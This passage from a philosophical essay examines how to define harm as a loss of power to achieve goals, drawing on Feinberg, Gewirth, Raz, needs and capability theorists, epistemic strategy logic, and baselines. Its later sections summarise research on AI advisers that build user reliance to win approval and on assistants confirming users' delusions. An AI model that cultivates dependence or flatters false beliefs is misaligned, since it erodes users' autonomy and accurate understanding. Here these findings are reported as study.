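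Feinberg's view of manipulation can be inferred from his discussion of corrupting someone's character. He contrasts theories that base a person's interests on what the person wants with those that base them on what would be ideal for the person. On the second kind of theory, making someone greedy harms them even if they prosper and never regret it. Feinberg rejects this. He thinks it would be good for a dishonest man who is content and doing well to improve, but not in the man's interest. On his view, corrupting someone harms them only if they already had an interest in being good. By the same reasoning, the uncle harmed his niece when he talked her out of medicine, because she already had a stake in becoming a doctor.

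A young child has no such earlier stake. The philosopher Stanley Benn argued that we serve children's interests by teaching them to want the right things, whatever they want now. Feinberg replied that this kind of education gives a child a new interest in having a good character, rather than serving one the child already has. He accepted that corrupting a young child therefore does the child no direct harm, so long as the child will still have the means to pursue its own interests effectively. His position is consistent, but it is hard to accept for a slave's child whom the farmer brings up to want nothing beyond the farm, since limiting the child's ambitions makes it easier to provide the means to achieve them.

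### The conditions of action

Another approach is to ask what an agent must have to pursue any goals at all. The moral philosopher Alan Gewirth, in *Can Utilitarianism Justify Any Moral Rights?*, argued that every agent has to claim rights to freedom and well-being, which he called "the necessary conditions of his action and of his successful action in general". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* explains freedom as control of one's behaviour by one's own unforced choice. Well-being, in Gewirth's sense, means the general conditions a person needs to act, and to keep and extend the capacity to act successfully, rather than happiness. These conditions include life, physical integrity, self-esteem and education.

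This list stays the same when someone comes to want less. The captive still lacks freedom in his tenth year, even if he has stopped wanting it. The list also includes some things whose absence can lead people to adapt in this way, since people with little education or self-esteem may not think of wanting much.

Gewirth offered his theory as an account of rights, not as a definition of harm. It is relevant here because he tries to show that their own aims commit agents to the list, so nobody has to impose it. An agent who pursues any purpose must hold that "I must have freedom and well-being." Suppose she denies having a right to them. She must then deny that other people ought to leave them alone, so she must accept that others may take them away and therefore that she may be without them. This contradicts what she held at the start, so she has to claim the right. At this stage, the right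 rests only on her own purposes. It becomes a moral right when she sees that every other agent can make the same claim.

Martin Golding objected that the opening "must" only describes what the agent's purposes require, while the closing "may" concerns permission, so the two do not contradict each other. He also objected that an agent with no use for the language of rights could decline to assert or deny any rights. Gewirth replied that the opening "must" already expresses a demand. He argued that an agent whose life is in danger will accept that she ought to do what saves her, and therefore that other people ought not to stop her.

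A definition of harm requires only the starting point of this argument, that agents need freedom and well-being for their purposes. But the captive casts doubt on this, since he achieves his few purposes without freedom. *Gewirthian Prudence, Generic Agency, and Moral Rights* (2024) addresses the same difficulty by asking why a prudent agent should claim what agents in general need, instead of what her own purposes require. It proposes that prudence, as Gewirth understands it, obliges her to identify with the role of an agent in general. If so, the captive has reason to value freedom even though none of his present goals depends on it. Otherwise, an observer who counts his lack of freedom as a loss is applying a standard that the captive could consistently reject.

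The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), started from the idea of an autonomous life, which people largely shape through their own choices. Such a life requires suitable mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation. Raz imagined a man trapped for life in a pit, with enough food to live on. The man can choose only things like whether to eat now or later and whether to scratch his ear. He has many options, as the courier did with her screen of 256 pictures, but not an adequate range. The captive's options are better, though still plainly inadequate. Raz's condition of independence also explains what the uncle did wrong at the first step, since manipulation can distort how a person arrives at her goals even when it leaves all her options open.

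Raz's account creates a problem for the 2004 definition, however. According to Tahzib's *What Is the Explanatory Role of the Harm Principle*, Raz held that judgements about harm depend on earlier judgements about people's rights and duties. Conte and Paolucci wanted an observer to identify the harm first and then ask who should answer for it. The observer could not follow that order if recognizing a harm required already knowing people's rights and duties.

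For Shiffrin, a harm conflicts with a person's will or is cut off from it. She wants to explain why preventing harm seems to matter more than providing equal or even larger benefits, which is difficult if a harm merely makes someone worse off and a benefit makes someone better off. The captive is a hard case for the part of her view about conflict, because his will no longer conflicts with his situation. Shiffrin can still say that slavery impedes the exercise of his will, whatever he wills. But then his capacity to choose is what matters, and her view comes close to Gewirth's.

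### Needs and capabilities

In *A Theory of Human Need* (1991), Len Doyal and Ian Gough looked for conditions that people need in every culture. Gough, in *Lists and thresholds*, restates their definition of serious harm as "fundamental disablement in the pursuit of one's vision of the good", and also describes it as an impediment to taking part successfully in society. On this account, serious harm is different from anxiety or unhappiness, and a need is a goal that everyone must achieve to avoid serious harm. Doyal and Gough identify two basic needs, health and autonomy. Autonomy depends on a person's mental capacities, their understanding of their culture, and their opportunities to do things that matter in it.

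From these basic needs, Doyal and Gough derive eleven intermediate ones, including nutritious food and clean water, protective housing, a secure childhood, economic security and appropriate education. Something belongs on the list only if it contributes to health or autonomy in every culture. They leave out sexual relationships, for example, because some people live healthy and autonomous lives without them. The foods and houses that meet these needs can vary from place to place.

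The captive may well be in good health and understand the farm thoroughly. He also takes part in the life of his society, in the position it gives him. Gough acknowledges that even very oppressed people make choices, which makes it difficult to say how few opportunities are too few. The captive's case is clearer once the theory includes *critical autonomy*, the capacity to compare the rules of one's culture with others, work with other people to change them and, if necessary, leave. He can do none of these things. But the development scholar Des Gasper objected that Doyal and Gough derive needs from the avoidance of serious harm and then use them to support much more ambitious goals. He thought that critical autonomy required a separate and stronger defence. The theory's clearest basis for condemning the captive's situation is therefore the one whose connection with harm is most open to dispute.

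*Needs, harms, and liberalism* (McLeod, Shaw and Tanyi, 2025) defines harm in a form close to Conte and Paolucci's, with needs in place of goals. On this definition, one agent harms another being by causing or prolonging bodily damage that takes away, weakens or suspends a power the being has to meet its needs, or that prevents such a power from developing. An agent also harms a being by causing or prolonging surroundings that interfere with developing or fully exercising such powers. For persons, harm also includes interference with the capacities to judge what is just and to form a conception of a good life, which the paper takes from the political philosopher John Rawls.

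These needs are mainly *absolute* ones, which a being cannot give up at will. A hunger striker can refuse food but can't stop needing it. This makes the definition resistant to adaptation, because a captive who talks himself out of wanting something he needs still needs it. McLeod and colleagues think that captivity typically harms a jaguar in a zoo because it cannot use its powers to hunt, even though it may eat more regularly than it would in the wild. The well-fed captive likewise gets his food without the power to get it for himself. The niece could argue that her uncle's pressure interfered with forming her own conception of a good life, and so harmed her before he ever wrote to the university.

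Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum's capability approach also distinguishes what people have from what they are able to have. Gough quotes Sen's definition of a *functioning* as "what she or he manages to do or to be". A person's capability is the set of functionings she could choose. This is very close to the power to achieve goals, except that it also includes functionings that aren't among her goals. The captive has a small capability set, even if he is happy with what it contains.

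Capability also distinguishes the captive from a contented nun. Like him, she may own nothing, rarely go out and want nothing more. But if she can leave the convent, she has the power to live otherwise, and he does not. Nussbaum says the political goal for adults should be capability rather than functioning, which Gough illustrates with the difference between fasting and starving. An account based only on present goals would not distinguish the two, and one based only on how people actually live might count both as harmed.

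Sen and Nussbaum disagree about who should decide which capabilities are important. Sen prefers to leave this to public discussion and has not drawn up a fixed list. Nussbaum proposes ten central capabilities and holds that a just society must bring every citizen up to a threshold in each. Her list includes bodily integrity, practical reason, affiliation with others, play, and living in a fruitful relationship with animals and nature. Gough finds it incredible that this relationship with animals and nature should rank alongside bodily integrity, and Nussbaum acknowledges that people do not yet agree about it.

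### One eccentric ambition

Defining harm by needs and capabilities works better than defining it by present goals when someone wants too little, but less well when someone wants one unusual thing very much. Suppose a retired postman has spent thirty years trying to ring every church bell in his county, and the parish sells the last one for scrap before he can ring it. He can no longer achieve his goal, but the sale leaves his basic needs and general capabilities almost unchanged.

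If present goals count, the postman has lost nearly everything he cared about achieving. Feinberg can agree, because the postman's goal was stable and long-range, and he could reasonably hope to reach it by his own efforts. Shiffrin's account could also treat the loss as a harm if it is serious enough to set his circumstances at odds with his will. But the postman is still healthy, free, educated and able to take part in society, so he has kept what Gewirth considers necessary for successful action in general. If Raz's test is whether someone has an adequate range of options, the postman passes that too.

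Doyal and Gough's definition of serious harm seems to cover him, because he can no longer pursue his own vision of the good. But their list of needs includes only what everyone needs, and hardly anyone needs a particular church bell. He has lost a capability, though not one on Nussbaum's list. McLeod and colleagues would not call his ambition an absolute need so long as he can give it up, but if he is too obsessed to do so, their test comes uncomfortably close to counting the obsession as a need.

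A measure that gives every possible goal equal weight would record almost no loss, because the bell would be one item in an enormous list. That result is odd for a theory about the power to achieve *one's* goals. The parish may have done nothing wrong, and his loss may matter less to other people than a neighbour's loss of clean water. But he has still lost the power to do the thing he most wanted to do, and a definition that leaves this out fails to account for his own goals.

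### Beings with few goals or none

Suppose lead in the water damages a newborn's brain. It is natural to say that the baby has already lost something. But the baby wants milk, warmth and sleep, and can get them as well as before. If only present goals count, the loss seems to begin years later, when the child first wants something that the damage has put out of reach. McLeod and colleagues can directly count the damage as an immediate loss, because their definition includes damage that prevents a power from developing. Feinberg can say that health is a means to whatever ulterior goals the child will have, but he then has to count goals that don't exist yet.

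An unconscious patient still has goals, just as a student who wants to qualify as an architect still has that goal while asleep. *If You Can Understand This Essay, Then You Have Moral Rights* similarly describes someone in deep sleep, in Gewirth's terms, as a purposive agent who is temporarily not acting. If an error during an operation deafens a violinist, she has therefore lost the power to achieve goals that she still has under the anaesthetic.

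This reasoning doesn't extend to a patient who will never wake, because he will not act again and the conditions of action no longer serve any purpose of his. In discussing death, Feinberg suggests treating a person's interests as the things that are harmed, so that an event can defeat the goals someone had earlier, even if the person no longer exists. On this view, an injury that made the coma permanent would be a harm because of the goals the patient had before it. A second injury would not be a harm if he could never feel it and it changed nothing he had ever wanted. McLeod and colleagues could still call the second injury a harm if it weakened one of his remaining powers to meet his body's needs, such as the power to breathe.

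Animals have goals, but perhaps not the kind these theories require. A jaguar wants to eat but may have no long-range objectives. Gewirth's argument about what an agent must claim cannot apply to a being that makes no claims, though an animal plainly needs certain conditions to act successfully. McLeod and colleagues extend harm even to organisms without consciousness, so a fungus harms an oak if it weakens the oak's power to draw water.

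They also hold that inanimate things have no needs of their own. So if the 2004 definition referred to needs instead of goals, it would cover oaks but no longer cover universities. A university without its licence can no longer achieve its goals, but it isn't an organism and has no biological needs. Doyal and Gough would not say it has needs either, since they attribute needs to individuals and give societies a separate list of preconditions. Conte and Paolucci wanted to include institutions among the victims, so this is a serious difficulty for any definition based only on needs. Gewirth's approach is easier to extend, because a university or a trading program needs some control over its decisions and some resources to pursue any goals at all.

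The table applies the accounts to these cases. Most of the verdicts follow from the philosophers' definitions, but the philosophers did not state them.

| What counts | Contented slave | Postman's last bell | Newborn with brain damage | Well-fed jaguar in a zoo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present goals only | No harm, if he has adapted completely | Harm | No harm yet | Perhaps no harm |
| Interests (Feinberg) | Harm, if liberty is a welfare interest | Harm | Harm, if future goals count | Unclear |
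| Conditions of action (Gewirth) | Harm | No harm | Harm, if future agency counts | Outside the argument for rights |
| Options for an autonomous life (Raz) | Harm | No harm, if adequate options remain | Harm to future autonomy | Does not apply |
| Exercise of the will (Shiffrin) | Harm, if slavery impedes his will without conflicting with it | Harm, if serious enough | Unclear | Unclear |
| Universal human needs (Doyal and Gough) | Harm, most clearly through lost critical autonomy | No harm by the list | Harm | Does not apply |
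| Powers to meet needs (McLeod and colleagues) | Harm | No harm, unless he cannot give up the ambition | Harm | Harm |
| Capabilities (Sen and Nussbaum) | Harm | A small loss for Sen; not on Nussbaum's list | Harm | Depends on extending the approach to animals |

### Who decides what matters

If only present goals count, the victim decides which goals matter, even if the observer has to work out what they are. All the other accounts require someone to decide which interests, options or needs a person has, whether or not she wants them. McLeod and colleagues observe that people can know their desires by introspection, but can't discover their needs that way. This fits Conte and Paolucci's use of an outside observer, but it also gives the observer a reason to overrule the victim.

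To limit this power, Doyal and Gough rely on both what doctors and social scientists know about causes and what the people concerned know from their own lives. Their best evidence for a universal need concerns health. People from different cultures may explain tuberculosis or severe depression in incompatible ways, but the symptoms disable them similarly. Depression, for instance, brings hopelessness and a lack of energy in widely different societies. This supports including mental and physical health on the list, but it supports including critical autonomy less strongly, since no comparable set of symptoms shows that someone lacks it.

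The philosopher Kate Soper described a dilemma for any theory of universal needs. If it defines needs only as whatever life and a good life require, hardly anyone will disagree, but a government can't use the definition to decide what to provide. The more specific the definition, the more likely it is to present one culture's idea of a good life as a need of everyone. Soper thought that Doyal and Gough faced this problem openly, and she preferred their project to relativism, the view that standards of need are valid only within a culture. But she called their list of needs "somewhat puritanical and limited". Gasper similarly complained that it leaves out things like sex and religion, which matter greatly to many people but aren't necessary for everyone.

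In his reply, Doyal conceded that self-appointed authorities have often used talk of needs to justify their power. But he argued that relativists can't do without a universal standard. If they think a society with many ways of life is better than a dictatorship, they presumably think people do better in it, and they have to say what doing better means. They also can't account for the serious harm that a culture may do to its weaker members.

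This is a good answer to relativists, but Soper was not a relativist and agreed with Doyal that we need some general standard. Doyal's argument shows that anyone who condemns slavery everywhere must have a standard that applies everywhere, but it doesn't show what that standard should contain or how high it should be. In practice, Doyal and Gough used the best-performing country as their standard, which they judged to be Sweden in the late 1980s. They proposed Costa Rica as a more attainable standard for middle-income countries and Sri Lanka for poor ones. Someone who accepts Doyal's whole case against relativism could still wonder whether falling short of Sweden is a harm.

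Nussbaum tries to take people's own wants into account without letting their adaptation to circumstances decide the matter. She gives more weight to judgements that people make when they are informed, respected as equals, and free from fear and desperate want. She also claims that people who have acquired a new capability don't want to give it up. Women who return to a traditional practice such as veiling, for example, rarely insist that every woman must do the same. This suggests that we could test the captive's case by freeing him, letting him live at home for a few years, and asking whether he would go back.

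The test is useful but not neutral, because freedom would change the captive's wants just as slavery did. Nussbaum acknowledges that education and equal respect shape people's desires. People who have taken up smoking often don't want to give it up either, but that doesn't show they were missing something before. The test works best when there is an independent reason to trust the later judgement, such as that the captive now knows both ways of life and nobody is threatening him. Gough also argues that Nussbaum hasn't systematically checked her list against the values and experiences of poor people, though her own method seems to require it.

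Claassen and Düwell (2012) argue in *The Foundations of Capability Theory* that the idea of a dignified human life can't serve as the standard Nussbaum wants it to be, and that Gewirth's theory can help to select and justify the capabilities that matter. Their proposal is attractive because we don't have to agree on what makes a life dignified before asking whether a person needs something in order to act, but the resulting list of capabilities would still leave out the postman's bell.

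The most promising course for the 2004 definition is to count two sets of goals, similar to Feinberg's two kinds of interest. The first contains the goals the agent actually has, which is enough to recognize the postman's loss. The second contains the general conditions for forming and pursuing goals at all, which the captive lacks and the newborn lost because of the lead. These should include being able to form goals without someone else steering the process, or the definition will again fail to cover the uncle's first step. For an institution, the second set would contain things like legal standing and control over a budget.

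Someone still has to draw up the second set and decide how much weight to give it against the first. The risk of paternalism is smaller if the observer uses the set only to identify a loss, without forcing anything on the person who suffered it. Feinberg insisted on this restraint. *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* quotes his view that a person who rashly endangers his own life must still be the one to decide what to do with it, as long as others' interests are not directly involved. An observer could therefore find that slavery had harmed the captive, and the farmer would have to let him go. But nobody would have the right to send him home if he then chose to stay on as a paid labourer, with the same bed and quiet evenings.

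## Harm that the victim does not know of

People can lose power without knowing it, unlike the contented slave, who knew that he was not free but had stopped minding. Suppose a retired teacher keeps 80,000 euros with a financial adviser. In March the adviser moves the money into his own account and starts posting her a forged statement every quarter. She plans to buy a flat in two years and feels as secure as ever. By the 2004 definition, she suffered a social harm in March, because she lost the power to buy the flat.

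The teacher is harmed when she loses her savings, even if she only finds out later. If harm required the victim to believe she had been harmed, the auditor who tells her about the loss would cause the harm, and the adviser could protect her from it by forging better statements. Her distress would also be hard to explain, since she is upset that her savings have already gone.

Believing that one has been harmed is not sufficient for harm either. A man may be sure that a restaurant overcharged him by 20 euros last week when in fact he misread the bill. He has as much money as he should and can do as much with it, so by this definition he has not been harmed.

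The theft harms the teacher only if it reduces what she can do. If the adviser's firm would refund her on demand, she can still buy the flat, and the firm bears the loss. Or suppose a clerk takes 500 euros from her account at midnight and puts it back at six. The definition counts this as a very small harm to her while it lasts, but the clerk's dishonesty is a much better reason to object.

### Three claims about belief

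Conte and Paolucci write that a state can be a social harm "even independent of y's beliefs", where y is the victim. They don't specify which beliefs they mean, and the phrase could express any of three claims:

1. Harm does not depend on whether the victim believes that she has suffered harm.
2. Harm does not depend on what the victim thinks is in her interest.
3. Harm does not depend on any of the victim's beliefs.

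The cases of the teacher and the restaurant support claim 1, but claim 2 goes further. Suppose a man wants to stay healthy and believes that the lead pipes in his house are good for him. The lead reduces his power to stay healthy, whatever he thinks of it. McLeod and colleagues similarly treat needs as one standard for judging whether people value the right things. On this view, even pain is only a symptom, which usually indicates that something is wrong but can mislead. Claim 2 is easy to accept when someone is mistaken about means, as with the pipes. When someone seems mistaken about ends, as with a slave who has adapted to slavery, whether they are harmed depends on which goals count.

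Claim 3 is false. Knowledge is part of ability, as Falcone and Castelfranchi hold, so what people believe affects what they can do.

### The safe and the bridge

The teacher inherits her aunt's safe, which has 10,000 euros in it. The safe opens with a six-digit code that her aunt never told anyone, and it locks for good after five wrong attempts. Like the visitor at the door with the keypad, she could press the right keys but doesn't know which they are.

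Logicians who study what agents can bring about treat a strategy as a rule that tells an agent what to do in each situation. She cannot follow the rule "press the right code", because it would have her press different keys in situations that look the same to her. In the logic that *Playing to Learn, or to Keep Secret* (2023) uses, a strategy must prescribe the same choice in all situations that the agent cannot tell apart. Logicians call such a strategy *uniform*.

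Uniformity alone doesn't exclude a lucky guess. If the code happens to be 482913, then "press 482913" is a uniform strategy, and it works. *Dealing with imperfect information in Strategy Logic* (2019) therefore distinguishes three meanings of the claim that an agent can achieve a goal. The basic meaning is that some uniform strategy would achieve it. On the *de dicto* reading, the agent must also know that such a strategy exists, though she may not know which one it is. On the *de re* reading, there must be a particular strategy that she knows will work. If K stands for "the agent knows that", the last two differ only in the position of K:

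*de dicto*: K (there is a strategy s such that s works)

*de re*: there is a strategy s such that K (s works).

The teacher knows that some code opens the safe, so she has *de dicto* knowledge, but she doesn't know which code it is. *Reasoning about Knowledge and Strategies* (2014) gives a small game with the same structure. Player A secretly chooses 0 or 1, and then player B chooses 0 or 1. B knows that one of her two moves will let A win, but she can't tell which. A knows which move works, having made the secret choice, but B is the one who has to make it.

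A false belief can block an option in a different way. The bridge on the courier's route is open again, but someone tells her it is still shut, and she believes it. She needs no secret code, because she knows how to drive across. But she doesn't know that driving across would get her to the six villages beyond the river, and she doesn't think anything else would.

| Case | Would some strategy she can follow work? | Does she know that one would? | Does she know which one? |
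|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, with the code in her diary | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Safe, with the code unknown | Yes | Yes | No |
| Open bridge that she believes is shut | Yes | No | No |
| Savings that the adviser has stolen | No | No, though she thinks she does | No |

The *de re* reading comes closest to what people ordinarily mean by the power to achieve a goal. Taken strictly, it requires too much, since nobody knows for certain that a bridge will hold. A more useful version measures power by how likely the agent is to succeed, given what she knows. The teacher at the safe has a five in a million chance. The courier's loss depends on how easily she could learn the truth and whether she has any reason to try. She loses only the time it takes to make a phone call if she would routinely ring the council before each trip, but she may go without the six villages for months if she has no reason to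 doubt the lie.

Knowledge also complicates the claim that believing oneself harmed is not enough for harm. Suppose the teacher's savings are safe, but she misreads a genuine statement and concludes that someone has stolen them. She stops looking at flats. While the mistake lasts, she knows of no way to buy one, so her false belief has caused a real loss of power. The man in the restaurant is different because his mistake hides no option from him. Claim 1 still holds, because if the teacher had instead come to believe that she had happily given her savings to her nephew, she would have lost the same power without thinking herself harmed.

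### Deception

On this account, a lie harms people when it takes away knowledge they need to use an option. Whoever told the courier that the bridge was shut may have harmed her as much as if they had closed it. A lie about the height of a mountain she will never visit does her no harm if nothing she wants depends on it, though the liar may still have wronged her. The adviser's forged statements harmed the teacher beyond the theft itself, because they took away her chance to call the police while he still had her money.

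Conte and Paolucci discuss a woman who notices that her best friend's husband is having an affair. They write that if she says nothing, people may later hold her responsible for the harm her friend suffered "in the meantime", before finding out. They say this harm is to the friend's reputation, because she has looked foolish in front of everybody.

That explanation doesn't cover an affair that nobody else has noticed, because the wife's reputation is then intact. Her husband has thwarted her goal of having a faithful husband, but his fidelity was never fully in her power. If she would leave an unfaithful husband, though, the secrecy takes away her power to act on that resolve. She is free to leave at any time, but she doesn't know that she has this reason to.

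### Counting on someone

Belief has a different role in another of their examples, where the victim's trust makes his loss greater. John can't send an urgent fax himself, so his colleague Mary promises to do it. Suppose she puts the pages in the machine and leaves without checking, and the fax doesn't go through. Because John was counting on her, he has passed up other ways of sending it, which may no longer be available by evening. He may also have gone ahead with plans that depended on the fax.

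John's belief therefore helps to cause the harm but is not the harm itself. If the fax had gone through, he would have believed the same thing and lost nothing. It makes more sense to date his losses from when his alternatives ran out than from when he learns the truth, although Conte and Paolucci might suggest the later date when they describe the losses as following from the "disconfirmation" of what he expected. The office that might have sent the fax would be closed whether he discovered the failure an hour later or the next morning.

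### An adviser that can only talk

People can also lose power gradually, by getting used to doing as someone suggests. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, studies this mathematically for an AI system that can only give advice. Such a system seems safe because the user is free to ignore it. He describes a driver who starts asking an assistant for directions. The directions are usually right, so she stops checking them. A year later she follows every turn and could not work out the route alone, although she still wants to go to the same places.

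In the model, the person follows the advice with probability ε in each round and otherwise acts on a plan of her own. Her reliance changes from one round to the next:

ε(next) = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε).

Here η is how strongly the latest message builds reliance, and δ is how quickly reliance fades. Oberman sets four conditions for measuring power in this setting:

- The measure must not depend on assumptions about how likely the person is to have one goal or another.
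- It must track the ability to make outcomes different, and not how good the available outcomes happen to be.
- The adviser's power must be zero if its messages have no effect. If the person always complies, it must equal the power of an agent that acts directly.
- The person's loss must come out as a single number, by subtraction from what she could originally attain.

He then defines the person's power as what she can guarantee whatever the adviser says:

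W(x, ε) = max over π of min over σ of V(x, ε, π, σ).

V measures how well things go from state x, judged by a given goal. The person chooses her plan π to maximize V, and the adviser chooses its messages σ to minimize it. V has a separate value for each goal she might have, and the subtraction requires only the value for the goal she actually started with.

Oberman's central lemma is that W never rises as ε rises, whatever the goal. The proof shows that an adviser with more influence can imitate one with less by using the extra influence to tell the person to do what she was going to do anyway. This requires that the adviser can recommend any action open to her, and that her own plan, which she uses when she isn't following the advice, ignores what the messages say.

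In the simplest example, a person chooses in each round between a hard task that she values and an easy one that she doesn't. Without an adviser, she always chooses the hard task. If ε is 0.3 and the adviser keeps recommending the easy task, she can count on doing the hard one in only seven rounds out of ten.

A system that advises users can have a reason to build reliance even if it does not want power. Oberman assumes that the system's reward is the user's approval, and that users who already defer to it rate the same answer more highly. A message that builds reliance is slightly less useful, so it lowers approval at first but raises it later. With the numbers in his example, building reliance increases total approval only if the conversation lasts at least 16 rounds. If the conversation has no end, the system in his model builds reliance for 64 rounds, by which time it directs about 47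 per cent of the user's choices.

Oberman also writes that people do not feel this drift as a loss. That is plausible, but the model can't show it because it doesn't represent feelings. Its measure of lost power doesn't depend on whether the person notices the loss.

Because W assumes the most damaging messages, someone with an excellent adviser loses power by this measure even if she does better every day. Oberman chose this deliberately, following the republican tradition in political philosophy, which holds that people at another's mercy are unfree, however kindly they are treated. His overall index of loss does give credit for help that the adviser actually provides. A greater limitation is that nobody in the model learns anything from advice. The lemma covers only obeying advice, but much of the value of advice lies in what people do with it when they don't simply obey. For example,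 a real driver told by the assistant to turn left might guess that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route. Her knowledge, and so her power, would have increased.

### A million and a half conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for related losses in real use. They call people *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. They add that this "concerns outcomes, not capacities". If someone who values a forest asks an assistant to write a public comment about plans to clear it, and the comment misstates her position, then by their definition the assistant has disempowered her, even though she could have written an accurate one. Under the 2004 definition, the comment may thwart her goal, but it takes away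 little of her power if she can still send a correction.

Sharma and colleagues count a false belief about the height of a distant mountain as a slight disempowerment, but it is not a social harm if none of the person's goals depends on it. They think a person who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS need not be disempowered, while Oberman treats the driver who can't find her own way as a standard case of lost power. On the power account, whether losing a skill reduces someone's power depends on whether the alternatives can fail. A city driver who forgets how to navigate by the stars loses almost no power, but a sailor who forgets might not be able to get home if her receiver breaks.

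The sample was 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain work for Anthropic, which makes Claude. One language model screened out clearly irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest. Since a transcript seldom reveals a person's values, the team mainly rated the *potential* for disempowerment, such as an assistant confirming a user's delusion. In a test against human raters, more than 95 per cent of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of the human rating on a four-level scale.

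The model rated 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300, as having severe potential for distorted beliefs. Severe potential for distorted value judgements and for distorted actions was rarer, but each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 per cent of those on software. Users showed signs of having adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of all conversations, and of having acted against their own values in 0.018 per cent. The team detected no actual distortion of value judgements.

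Most users who had adopted distorted beliefs went on believing them, and some had ended relationships or lost money as a result. Those who had sent messages written by the assistant often regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Among over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those in which users had adopted distorted beliefs received a higher share of positive ratings than average, and those in which users had acted against their values received a lower share.

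We would expect this if people tend not to notice that their beliefs have become distorted. But the contrast is weaker evidence than it looks, because the raters recognized distorted actions partly by the user's regret, and people who regret following advice give it poor ratings. Sharma and colleagues think the rates are probably too low, since many users never return to the conversation to say what happened. The rates could also be too high, because the model had to judge from a transcript whether a belief was false, and it may occasionally have misjudged a true one, such as a user's belief that his colleagues are plotting against him.

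### The victim's own word

An old objection to judging strangers in this way is that people have special authority about their own minds. If a woman says that her back hurts or that she wants to become a nun, others need a strong reason to contradict her. It seems presumptuous to tell her that she has been harmed when she denies it, and it can be worse to tell her that she hasn't been harmed when she says she has. For example, a company doctor might dismiss a worker's complaint because he can lift as much as he did last year, even though lifting that much now leaves him in too much pain to do anything in the evening.

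The teacher knows better than anyone whether she wants a flat, but she has no special knowledge of the balance of an account that someone else controls. An observer can correct her about the money without claiming to know what she wants. The observer still depends on her for much of the evidence, because what she is able to do depends partly on what she knows. She may be the only one who can say which options she knows about, or how much pain and effort it takes her to use them.

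The risk of paternalism is small for most unnoticed losses, because the obvious remedy is to tell the victim. Telling the teacher about the theft gives her back some power and leaves her to decide what to do. The risk is greater when people know the same facts as the observer and still disagree. Raters for Sharma and colleagues classed an assistant's assurances to users that they were prophets or divine beings as a severe potential distortion. Most readers would agree, but a hostile official could use the same standard to treat any unpopular faith as an injury to its members. The researchers say that people must discover their own values, but they can't also let each user decide which beliefs are accurate, because then nobody could count as deceived.

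The moral psychologists Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray have argued that people judge an act immoral to the extent that they see someone damaging a vulnerable victim, and that they tend to see victims even in acts that others call victimless. This is a theory of moral judgement, so it can be true whether or not the perceived victims have lost anything. But it creates a difficulty for Conte and Paolucci's plan to have observers assess harm and assign responsibility. If neighbours disapprove of a widow's new partner, they may sincerely see damage to her children, although the children can do everything they could do before. Ignoring the victims' beliefs does not correct the neighbours' beliefs. Requiring observers to name a goal that has become harder to achieve, and to explain what has made it harder, partly guards against this error.

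### Offence and distress

McLeod and colleagues argue that offence and outrage are attitudes and therefore not harms. People always take offence at something, so they can't be offended by an act they have never heard of, though it may still harm them. Because only someone who can already judge what is right or good can take offence, they conclude that merely being offended neither prevents people from acquiring that ability nor takes it away. They also point out that offence is easier to fake convincingly than harm.

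The power account can add another reason. Suppose a man's goal is that nobody anywhere should mock his religion. A comedian who mocks it thwarts this goal but takes almost no power from him, because he already had little control over strangers, just as a football supporter has little control over a match.

McLeod and colleagues think that laws forbidding an ethnic group to travel freely within a country disrespect even villagers who would never have left home. But they don't count disrespect as a harm when it has no effect on a person. Under the 2004 definition, the laws do harm those villagers, because they have lost the power to leave, just as the shopkeeper lost her credit while her storeroom was full.

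The argument about offence covers only *mere* offence, so it doesn't settle whether distress with further effects is harmful. McLeod and colleagues count pain as harmful when it impairs people's capacity to meet their needs, and the same test suits distress. An insult that spoils someone's lunch doesn't impair this capacity, but months of abuse that leave him afraid to go outdoors clearly do. The harm is then his loss of ability, and his fear is its cause, much as John's trust in Mary was a cause of his loss. The test is less useful for small effects. If power comes in degrees, an insult that keeps a surgeon awake for an hour slightly reduces her chance of operating well, and an observer has to decide when a reduction is too slight to count.

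Severe distress that comes from a person's own convictions is the hardest case for McLeod and colleagues, who hold that nothing can be a harm if it affects the victim only through his conception of a good life. A devout man might be so shaken by a blasphemous play that he can't eat or work for a week, which seems to impair his capacity to meet his needs as much as a fever would. It is simpler to accept that the play harmed him and to treat whether the playwright should be held responsible as a separate question. The play did not harm anyone in the audience who was just as offended but went on eating and working as usual.

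## Reduced compared with what: baselines and causes

Conte and Paolucci's definition requires that a state of the world "reduces" the victim's power, but they do not specify what the reduction is measured from. The blasphemous play left the devout man unable to work for a week, which is a loss compared with the week before. But suppose he was already coming down with influenza that would have kept him in bed for the same seven days. He could not have worked that week even without the play, so it is no longer obvious that he lost anything by seeing it.

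### Three baselines

The situation with which one compares the victim's actual power is the *baseline*. There are three main candidates:

- the power the victim had before the event (the *historical* baseline)
- the power the victim would otherwise have had (the *counterfactual* baseline)
- the power the victim was entitled to have (the *entitlement* baseline).

Suppose the council closes the courier's bridge at noon by taking up its deck, which cuts the number of villages she can reach from eight to two. An hour later a flood comes down the valley that would have carried the deck away. On the historical baseline, she has lost six villages by the evening because of the closure. On the counterfactual baseline, the closure has made no difference by then, because the flood would have left her with two villages anyway. On the entitlement baseline, her loss depends on her rights. She has lost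 six villages if the bridge carried a public road that the council had to keep open in all weathers, but nothing she had a right to if it was a service bridge that the council let her use as a favour.

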